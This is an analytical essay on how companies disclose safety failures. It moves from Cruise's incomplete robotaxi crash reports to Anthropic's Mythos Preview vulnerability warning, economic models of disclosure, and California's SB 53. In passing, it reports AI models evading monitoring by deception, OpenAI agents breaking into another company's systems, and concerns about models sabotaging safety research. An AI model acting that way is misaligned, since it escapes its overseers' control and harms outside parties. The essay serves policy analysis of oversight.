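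Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to Local News Matters (2024), the car ran over her and stopped, but did not detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

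The order in force at the time required a report within one day and an update after ten days. Cruise filed both after the crash, but neither mentioned the dragging, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. The company disclosed it in another update the following month.

Leaving out the dragging was a serious omission because it was the part of the crash that showed a fault in Cruise's software, which moved the car with a person trapped beneath it. A human driver had caused the initial collision, so a reader of the early reports could have concluded that the Cruise car was merely unlucky.

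The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to show the regulators a video of the whole crash instead of describing it, but connection problems may have prevented some regulators from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise told the regulators about the dragging.

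NHTSA said it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise, according to SFist (2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it heard about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise's own recording therefore exposed the company, and regulators knew to ask for it because the crash happened on a public street in front of witnesses.

### What the omission cost

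The first and heaviest consequence came on 24 October 2023, when the Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's permission to run cars without drivers. The Department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

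The fines came later and were small for a company of Cruise's size. In June 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

In November, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets the company avoid trial if it keeps to certain terms, including annual reports to prosecutors. Courthouse News reports in *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* that officials took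 into account the company's prompt internal investigation and its cooperation.

General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. It is unclear how much the dragging, the incomplete reports, and the business itself each contributed to that decision.

A variation on Kaplow and Shavell's inequality shows when fines like these would be enough. Let *E* be what a company loses once regulators know about an event, such as its licence, whether it confessed or they found out. Let *K* be the extra penalty for hiding the event. A company that confesses loses *E*, and one that stays silent expects to lose *p* × (*E* + *K*), so it confesses when

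*K* ≥ *E* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

The extra penalty has to be only a ninth of what the company loses by being honest if the chance of discovery is 90%, but nine times that loss if the chance is 10%. Cruise's two federal fines came to $2 million. A penalty of that size would outweigh a loss of up to $18 million at a 90% chance of discovery, but only about $220,000 at 10%. The maximum fine under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, is $1 million, which would outweigh a loss of about $110,000 at 10%.

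Cruise's chance of discovery was probably close to the higher figure, since NHTSA could demand the video at any time, so hiding the dragging was a bad bet as well as a crime. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, among other things. Even a well-designed penalty may have little effect on tired people deciding what to tell a regulator the morning after a crash.

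An AI developer's logs may record an internal incident as fully as Cruise's video recorded the crash, but a regulator has to know to ask for them. Only a very large fine could compensate for a low chance of discovery. Raising that chance would probably be more practical, for example by letting inspectors check a random sample of logs against the company's reports.

### How the crash-reporting order has changed

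After the 2024 election, some people speculated that the new administration would repeal the standing order. Instead, it issued an amended version that took effect on 16 June 2025 and was still in force in 2026. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the amended order keeps the basic structure but significantly eases some duties.

The amended order drops the one-day deadline and gives companies up to five days to report (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies no longer have to report automated-vehicle crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association. If several companies are responsible for one vehicle, they no longer all have to report its crashes (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

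The longer deadline is sensible, because early reports are often wrong and NHTSA can do little with guesses. It would not have solved the problem with Cruise, whose ten-day report was also incomplete. Ending duplicate reports saves paperwork but removes a check, because when a car's manufacturer and its operator both had to report a crash, either could reveal what the other had left out.

Consumer Reports, which had urged the administration to keep the order, complained that the amendment did not meaningfully address underreporting. Gaps in the data could soon matter more. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The crash reports are meant partly to help NHTSA write such standards, and a report that omits what the car did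 after a collision gives the agency little help in setting requirements for that behavior.

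## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview: disclosure without a legal duty

Although Cruise had a legal duty to report its crash, it left out the worst part. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed alarming information about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. If frontier developers can be relied on to do this, legislators may not need to require them to disclose dangers.

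### What Anthropic published and what it held back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers can use to crash or take over a computer. It had found some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

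*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. They put a program in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run experiments. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

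Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also withheld the details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities, because the software's makers had not yet fixed them.

For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker, and acknowledged that some of their claims would be difficult to verify until then. A matching hash shows only that Anthropic had written the document by the time it published the hash,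 so someone still has to check that the flaw is real. Anthropic later added that, because of such delays, published flaws lag behind what its models can do.

The law may have required some of what Anthropic published that day. Anthropic's system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes tests under the company's "Frontier Compliance Framework", a name that suggests legal obligations. But the public warning about vulnerabilities and the offer of early access to defenders seem to have been Anthropic's own choice. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls this, in many respects, the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged.

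### Was the warning accurate?

Outsiders have since confirmed much of Anthropic's warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

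Most of the vulnerabilities were real, but fewer were serious than the first figures suggested. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings rated high or critical. According to figures in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, they confirmed that 91% were real, but only 62%, or more than a thousand, were of high or critical severity.

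Defenders have been slow to fix the vulnerabilities reported to them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities, including some found by models other than Mythos Preview, to 680 open-source projects. As far as it knew, the projects had fixed 629, or about 12%.

### How OpenAI responded

A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security workers access to less restricted models. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests for security work. Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post that this appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".

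It may have been, but OpenAI had started the programme in February. Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. In any case, giving defenders better tools is different from racing to build a more dangerous model. Clearer evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of others' progress comes from mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

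OpenAI soon had a comparable model, whether or not Anthropic's warning prompted it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result in the first test. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six.

Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, but a warning that a model is dangerously good at something does also advertise its ability. Mythos Preview is therefore an easy case for voluntary disclosure. A developer has much less incentive to disclose that it has lost control of an agent or that its monitoring does not work.

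### Why companies might disclose without a law

The argument that unravelling will bring out even unflattering facts goes back to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981.

Suppose three developers each sell an AI model, one with strong safeguards, one with average safeguards and one with weak ones. Customers who could tell the models apart would pay 90, 60 and 30 for them, respectively. Each developer knows how good its own safeguards are and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent but cannot lie.

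If all three developers stay silent, customers pay each of them the average, 60. The developer with strong safeguards can get 90 by proving that they are strong, so it discloses them.

Customers now know that a silent developer has average or weak safeguards, so they pay (60 + 30) / 2 = 45. The developer with average safeguards can get 60 by disclosing, so it discloses too.

That leaves only the developer with weak safeguards. Customers work out why it is silent and pay it 30, the same as they would if it disclosed the weakness, so they learn how strong each developer's safeguards are without a disclosure law.

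Later research asks when sellers withhold information and what regulation can add. Milgrom surveyed it in *What the Seller Won’t Tell You* (2008).

### Why unravelling stops

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that proving the quality of its safeguards costs a developer 20. The developer with strong safeguards still discloses, because 90 − 20 = 70 is more than the 60 it would receive by staying silent. The one with average safeguards would net only 60 − 20 = 40 by disclosing, so it stays silent and receives 45. Customers then cannot distinguish it from the developer with weak safeguards. If proof cost 50, all three would stay silent.

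Disclosure takes up an AI developer's staff time and may give its competitors useful information. The developer may also fear that publicity about a dangerous model will lead the government to restrict the model, as a US directive later did with Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

Unravelling also stops if customers cannot tell whether a developer has tested its model, because a developer with a bad result can then pass for one that never tested, as with the coatings. Hiding a bad result is even easier with internal models, because outsiders may not know that a model exists and so have no reason to be suspicious when its developer discloses nothing.

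People may also be too trusting when they notice that information is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

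In the example with three developers, trusting customers might keep paying 60 to a silent developer even after the first developer had disclosed. The developer with average safeguards would then gain nothing by disclosing. A business that buys AI services every month may learn from disappointing purchases. The public rarely gets such feedback about internal models, because it seldom finds out what a silent developer knew.

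### When a rival hears the warning

Ding's paper, which opens with the Mythos announcement, studies a different drawback of disclosure. In its scenario, a laboratory has verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. A warning prompts defenders to protect themselves. But advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often, so a rival can also take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and may accelerate, for example by starting its next training run early.

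Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, let *q* be the share that are advanced, meaning they have a lead the rival could still overcome. The rival accelerates only if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least *u*. For example, suppose that by accelerating the rival gains 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing if it is not, and loses 5 either way, including the added risk of an accident. Then *u* is 5/10.

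If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses *K_H* and any other laboratory loses a smaller amount, *K_L*, because it has less of a lead. Issuing a warning costs *k*, which covers work such as checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers. This cost varies by case and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and *C*.

Let *b* be everything the laboratory gains by warning. It includes protection from an accident that would hurt the laboratory too, and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Finally, let *x* be the chance that the rival accelerates after a warning. An advanced laboratory warns if *k* is less than *b* − *K_H* × *x*. The shares of advanced and other laboratories that warn, *z_H* and *z_L*, are therefore

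*z_H* = (*b* − *K_H* × *x*) / *C*,

*z_L* = (*b* − *K_L* × *x*) / *C*.

Suppose *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.5, *K_H* = 4, *K_L* = 2 and *C* = 12, with *b* = 4 initially. If the rival never accelerated, a third of each group would warn, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. That is above the rival's threshold of 50%, so it would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, no advanced laboratory would warn, and the rival would be accelerating in response to laboratories that were not ahead.

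The outcome settles between these extremes, where exactly half of all warnings come from advanced laboratories and the rival is indifferent. Ding's formula for *x* is

*x* = *b* / *b*†, where *b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*).

*b*† is the gain from warning at which the rival would start to accelerate every time. It equals 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.1 = 8, so *x* is 4/8, or 50%.

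Now suppose that a government subsidy raises *b* from 4 to 6.

| | *b* = 4 | *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 17% | 25% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 25% | 37.5% |
| Warnings per 100 dangerous findings | 20 | 30 |
| Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Accelerations per 100 dangerous findings | 10 | 22.5 |

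If the rival had not changed its behaviour, the subsidy would have raised the share of warnings that came from advanced laboratories. A higher share gives the rival more reason to accelerate, and when it does, some of those laboratories stay silent. An official who counted the warnings and checked who sent them would see 50% more warnings from the same mix of laboratories and think the subsidy a success, even though the number of accelerations had more than doubled.

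Whether this is dangerous depends on how much warnings help. In Ding's numerical example, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and an acceleration raises it by 4. When *b* is 4, each warning therefore reduces the risk by an average of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point. When *b* is 6, the reduction is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, so the 30 warnings don't change the risk on average. With a larger subsidy, they would increase it.

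Some subsidy can still be useful because, without one, a laboratory that would bear only a small part of the harm from an accident warns too rarely. In this example, the risk is lowest when *b* is 3.

Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid a shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk. The laboratory pays for the warning and may lose some of its lead, so it would warn only if doing so made an accident less likely overall. If the laboratory also gets outside rewards for warning, the warning may not reduce the risk. So if Altman was right about Anthropic's motives, the company's decision to publish is weaker evidence that publishing made anyone safer, though the patches are just as useful.

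### Public and confidential warnings

Suppose a laboratory can also warn defenders in confidence, without the rival finding out. Fewer defenders hear a confidential warning, so the laboratory gains 3 from it instead of 4.

An advanced laboratory that chooses confidentiality gives up 1 and avoids an expected loss of 4 × *x*. If *x* were above 25%, every advanced laboratory would choose confidentiality. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that were not ahead, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. So *x* falls from 50% to 25%. For every 100 dangerous findings, the number of warnings rises from 20 to about 27, of which about three are confidential. The number of accelerations falls from ten to about six.

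The confidential channel also makes subsidies safer. If the government adds 2 to the reward for both public and confidential warnings, a public warning still earns only 1 more than a confidential one, so *x* stays at 25% while more laboratories warn.

Under this model, legislators have reason to be careful about what they require. If a law made laboratories publish every dangerous finding, 60% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would accelerate after every report. With the accident figures above, each report would raise the risk by 1 point. Requiring confidential reports would avoid this if nothing leaked. Even if these reports reached fewer defenders and cut the risk by only 2 points each, they would be much better than public ones.

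A warning may be hard to keep from rivals. Google, which develops competing models, was one of Anthropic's launch partners. A report to a government agency or to the maintainers of one piece of software would probably reveal less about the model than giving a competitor access to it.

However, defenders may need that access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a contest in which defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only need a working attack. Attackers keep this advantage if both sides get the same model at once, but defenders get a head start if it is released to them first. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

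Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate what AI can do for attackers and defenders, so their reasoning is more convincing than their numbers. But that reasoning suggests acceleration could do harm by shortening defenders' head start, which lasts only while attackers lack a comparable model. A rival that sped up and released one widely would end it sooner.

### Which assumptions matter

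In Ding's model, a warning proves that a danger exists but does not directly reveal the sender's progress. Anthropic published coding test scores alongside its warning, so OpenAI could see how capable Mythos Preview was without having to infer it from the warning. Ding acknowledges this difference. The model fits better when a laboratory reports a danger without publishing its test scores.

The result also assumes that advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, which is why they stay silent more often. This is plausible if the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage the rival from investing, and a warning might slow the race.

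A more doubtful assumption is that the rival would keep to its planned pace if it heard no warning. Frontier developers may already be moving as fast as their money and chips allow. If so, a warning could change what they work on but could hardly make them work faster, which would weaken the competitive case against public warnings.

Other assumptions matter less. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at exactly 50% only because there is one rival with a known threshold. If the rival's costs are uncertain, that share rises slightly with the subsidy, but the subsidy still produces more warnings and more acceleration. The cost of warning also does not have to be spread evenly between 0 and *C*.

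When *b* is no more than *K_L*, which is 2 in the example, the model also has an outcome in which no laboratory warns. Each laboratory expects its rival to treat a warning as proof of a lead, so none issues one. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile. A laboratory without a lead has less to fear from warning, so the rival should conclude that an unexpected warning came from such a laboratory and keep to its planned pace.

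Nobody has yet measured how strongly AI developers react to each other's warnings. Ding points out that researchers would have to compare what a rival did after a warning with the computing and release schedules it had already set, but those schedules are usually private.

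## California's SB 53: publication and reporting duties for frontier developers

Anthropic seems to have published its warning about Mythos Preview by choice, but California requires frontier developers to disclose certain facts about their models under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to METR's comparison of the laws.

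### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

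Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Bad medical advice from a chatbot would not meet this definition, even if it made thousands of people ill.

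### What developers have to publish

Every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Another topic is internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law sets no standard for any of these topics, but a developer must follow its published framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

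When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in the system card it would probably have published anyway.

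Developers may remove details from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

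### What they report in confidence

Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

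Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. They include deaths or injuries that result when an outsider steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or when the developer loses control of the model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. If nobody has been harmed, the developer has to report only when a model used deception to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which was a borderline case under this definition.

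The report can be brief, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The state emergency office (Cal OES) has a page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a portal where the public can also report incidents.

### Whistleblowers and fines

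The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large under the law. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the law's fines don't apply to them.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. Other employees who report a violation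 can rely on California's general whistleblower law.

These protections may matter more than the fines. By the calculation used for Cruise, a $1 million penalty for hiding an incident outweighs only about $110,000 in losses from reporting it when the chance of discovery is 10%. Suppose that each employee who knows about an incident has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If five employees know, the chance that at least one of them speaks up is

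1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%,

and the fine would outweigh a loss of about $690,000. If 20 know, the chance is 88%, and the fine would outweigh a loss of about $7.2 million.

Real colleagues influence one another, so 20 people who all fear for the company may be no more likely to speak up than one. But the example suggests that a legislature could make a small fine more effective by protecting more people. California instead removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions through late amendments, which left outside testers and auditors without protection under those provisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the bill's final days.

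### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and requires more detailed frameworks. The reports go to New York's Department of Financial Services and, like California's, are exempt from public-records law. The bill sent to the governor in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but METR describes the fines in the final law as similar to California's.

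Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline. Its most distinctive requirement is an annual independent audit of every large developer, starting in January 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

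An auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

### Mandatory rules that offer nothing in return

Nearly all the duties in SB 53 are mandatory rules. A developer cannot get lighter treatment by telling the state more than the law requires, or avoid a duty by supplying better evidence.

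| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Does it make the developer find anything out? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Only what the framework promises to find out | The public |
| Publish basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | No | The public |
| Summarise risk assessments of a new model | Large developers | Only if the framework promises the assessments | The public |
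| Summarise assessments of internal use | Large developers | Only if the framework promises the assessments | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No | The Office of Emergency Services |

The law contains one ordinary default, a three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, which a developer can replace with another reasonable schedule by telling the emergency office in writing. The office may also designate a federal rule on incident reporting that developers can follow instead of California's. This would save them from reporting twice, but disclosing something would not earn them a lighter burden, because the federal rule has to be substantially equivalent or stricter.

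Illinois comes closer to making disclosure a condition of doing business. From January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could choose to pay instead of filing.

A penalty default encourages disclosure, but in one respect SB 53 can discourage it. A company that supplied good evidence under Proposition 65 could get a clear threshold and stop worrying about lawsuits, whereas a developer that makes precise promises under SB 53 gives the attorney general more to sue over. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run 20 specific tests on every model, releases five models a year, and accidentally skips 2% of the tests. It would commit two violations a year and face fines of up to $2 million if the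 state discovered both. A competitor that promises only "appropriate evaluations" could skip the same tests without clearly violating anything.

Publicity limits this to some extent, because a developer that weakens its framework has to justify the change in public, where journalists and competitors will read it. But a developer whose framework was vague from the start has nothing to explain. New York's requirement for more detail should help if officials there insist on it.

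### Whether anyone has to assess the risks

SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results, but it doesn't directly order them to assess their models. A large developer therefore cannot lawfully skip an assessment it has committed to in its framework, though it can commit to very little. According to the Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks.

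The wording on internal use gives developers even more discretion. The statute requires them to send the state "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, instead describes a duty to send an assessment of any such risks, which would force a company to produce one. Under the statute, a company's framework must still describe its approach to assessing these risks, but nothing in the law prevents that approach from being a short annual survey of its own staff.

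Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn about laws with this structure. If a company must report only when it conducts a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously. They do not name SB 53 in that passage, and the duty to follow a published framework makes the problem less severe in California. Still, when each developer writes its framework, it can decide how much it will have to find out, and the strategic ignorance that weakened chemical testing laws could begin at that stage.

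METR reads the similar provisions in Illinois more strictly. It reasons that because a developer must disclose both the assessments its framework calls for and their outcomes, the law requires it to conduct those assessments. This is correct, but the framework still determines which assessments are required.

A legislature could fix this by setting a minimum, such as requiring every developer to test whether a model can evade its monitoring before letting staff use the model widely. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that a company doesn't stand out as having problems because it looked hard for them. With so few frontier developers, though, anonymity would be hard to preserve.

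### The law as a source of evidence

California chose disclosure after rejecting a stricter bill. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training and independent audits, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for repeat offences. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been at least $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation had to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and then appointed a working group of experts.

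In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took "trust but verify" as its motto. The group argued that policymakers would make better decisions if they could see what AI developers had found. It gave the example of the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, gives the most developed version of this case. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks what they say. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and argues that California still needs better ways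 to evaluate models and fuller reporting of incidents.

Some of the same people have been involved throughout, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group, helped write the Carnegie report, and now works at Anthropic. The 2026 report is therefore not an independent assessment of the 2025 one, though this does not make the argument wrong.

Anthropic made a different argument for the bill. In a letter to the Assembly committee, it said that SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law, developers might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is plausible, and it suggests that the law's main benefit may be to preserve existing disclosures, a benefit that would be hard to measure.

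The legislature did much less about verification, so SB 53 relies mostly on trusting developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, and made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. The final version requires no audits, caps fines at $1 million, and keeps summaries of those assessments confidential.

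### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its February 2026 accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy. The Midas Project said that this rating required extra safeguards against a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

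OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on tests that approximate it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

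The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's promise when the company also worded it and ran the tests. OpenAI may well have been right about the model. But the attorney general would have had to prove that the framework required the safeguards and, if autonomy mattered, that the model was more autonomous than OpenAI's tests had found.

In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026, including one involving OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets out three tiers for each category except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini,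 2026) reports that OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 and the preview of GPT-5.6 did not assign the models to any tier.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger OpenAI had recently warned about.

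This accusation looks harder to answer than the one in February. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a summary of any assessment of a new model's catastrophic risks conducted under the developer's framework. If OpenAI made those estimates for its new models, it should have summarised them, and if it did not, it has to explain why it didn't follow the practice it described. But the framework also says that OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". A court might read that as allowing OpenAI to omit the estimates, or find that other tests in the system cards were close enough.

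Publication allowed a small nonprofit with no special access to compare two sets of public documents and find that they did not match. Proposition 65 lets a group like this sue after giving 60 days' notice, but under SB 53 only the attorney general can sue. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. California had reason to avoid the thousands of trivial cases that private enforcers have brought over chemicals. But with only a few large developers to sue, it could probably have allowed private suits without overwhelming the courts.

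### Checking a risk report

Comparing documents can reveal that an assessment is missing, but someone has to examine the evidence to tell whether an assessment is poor. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

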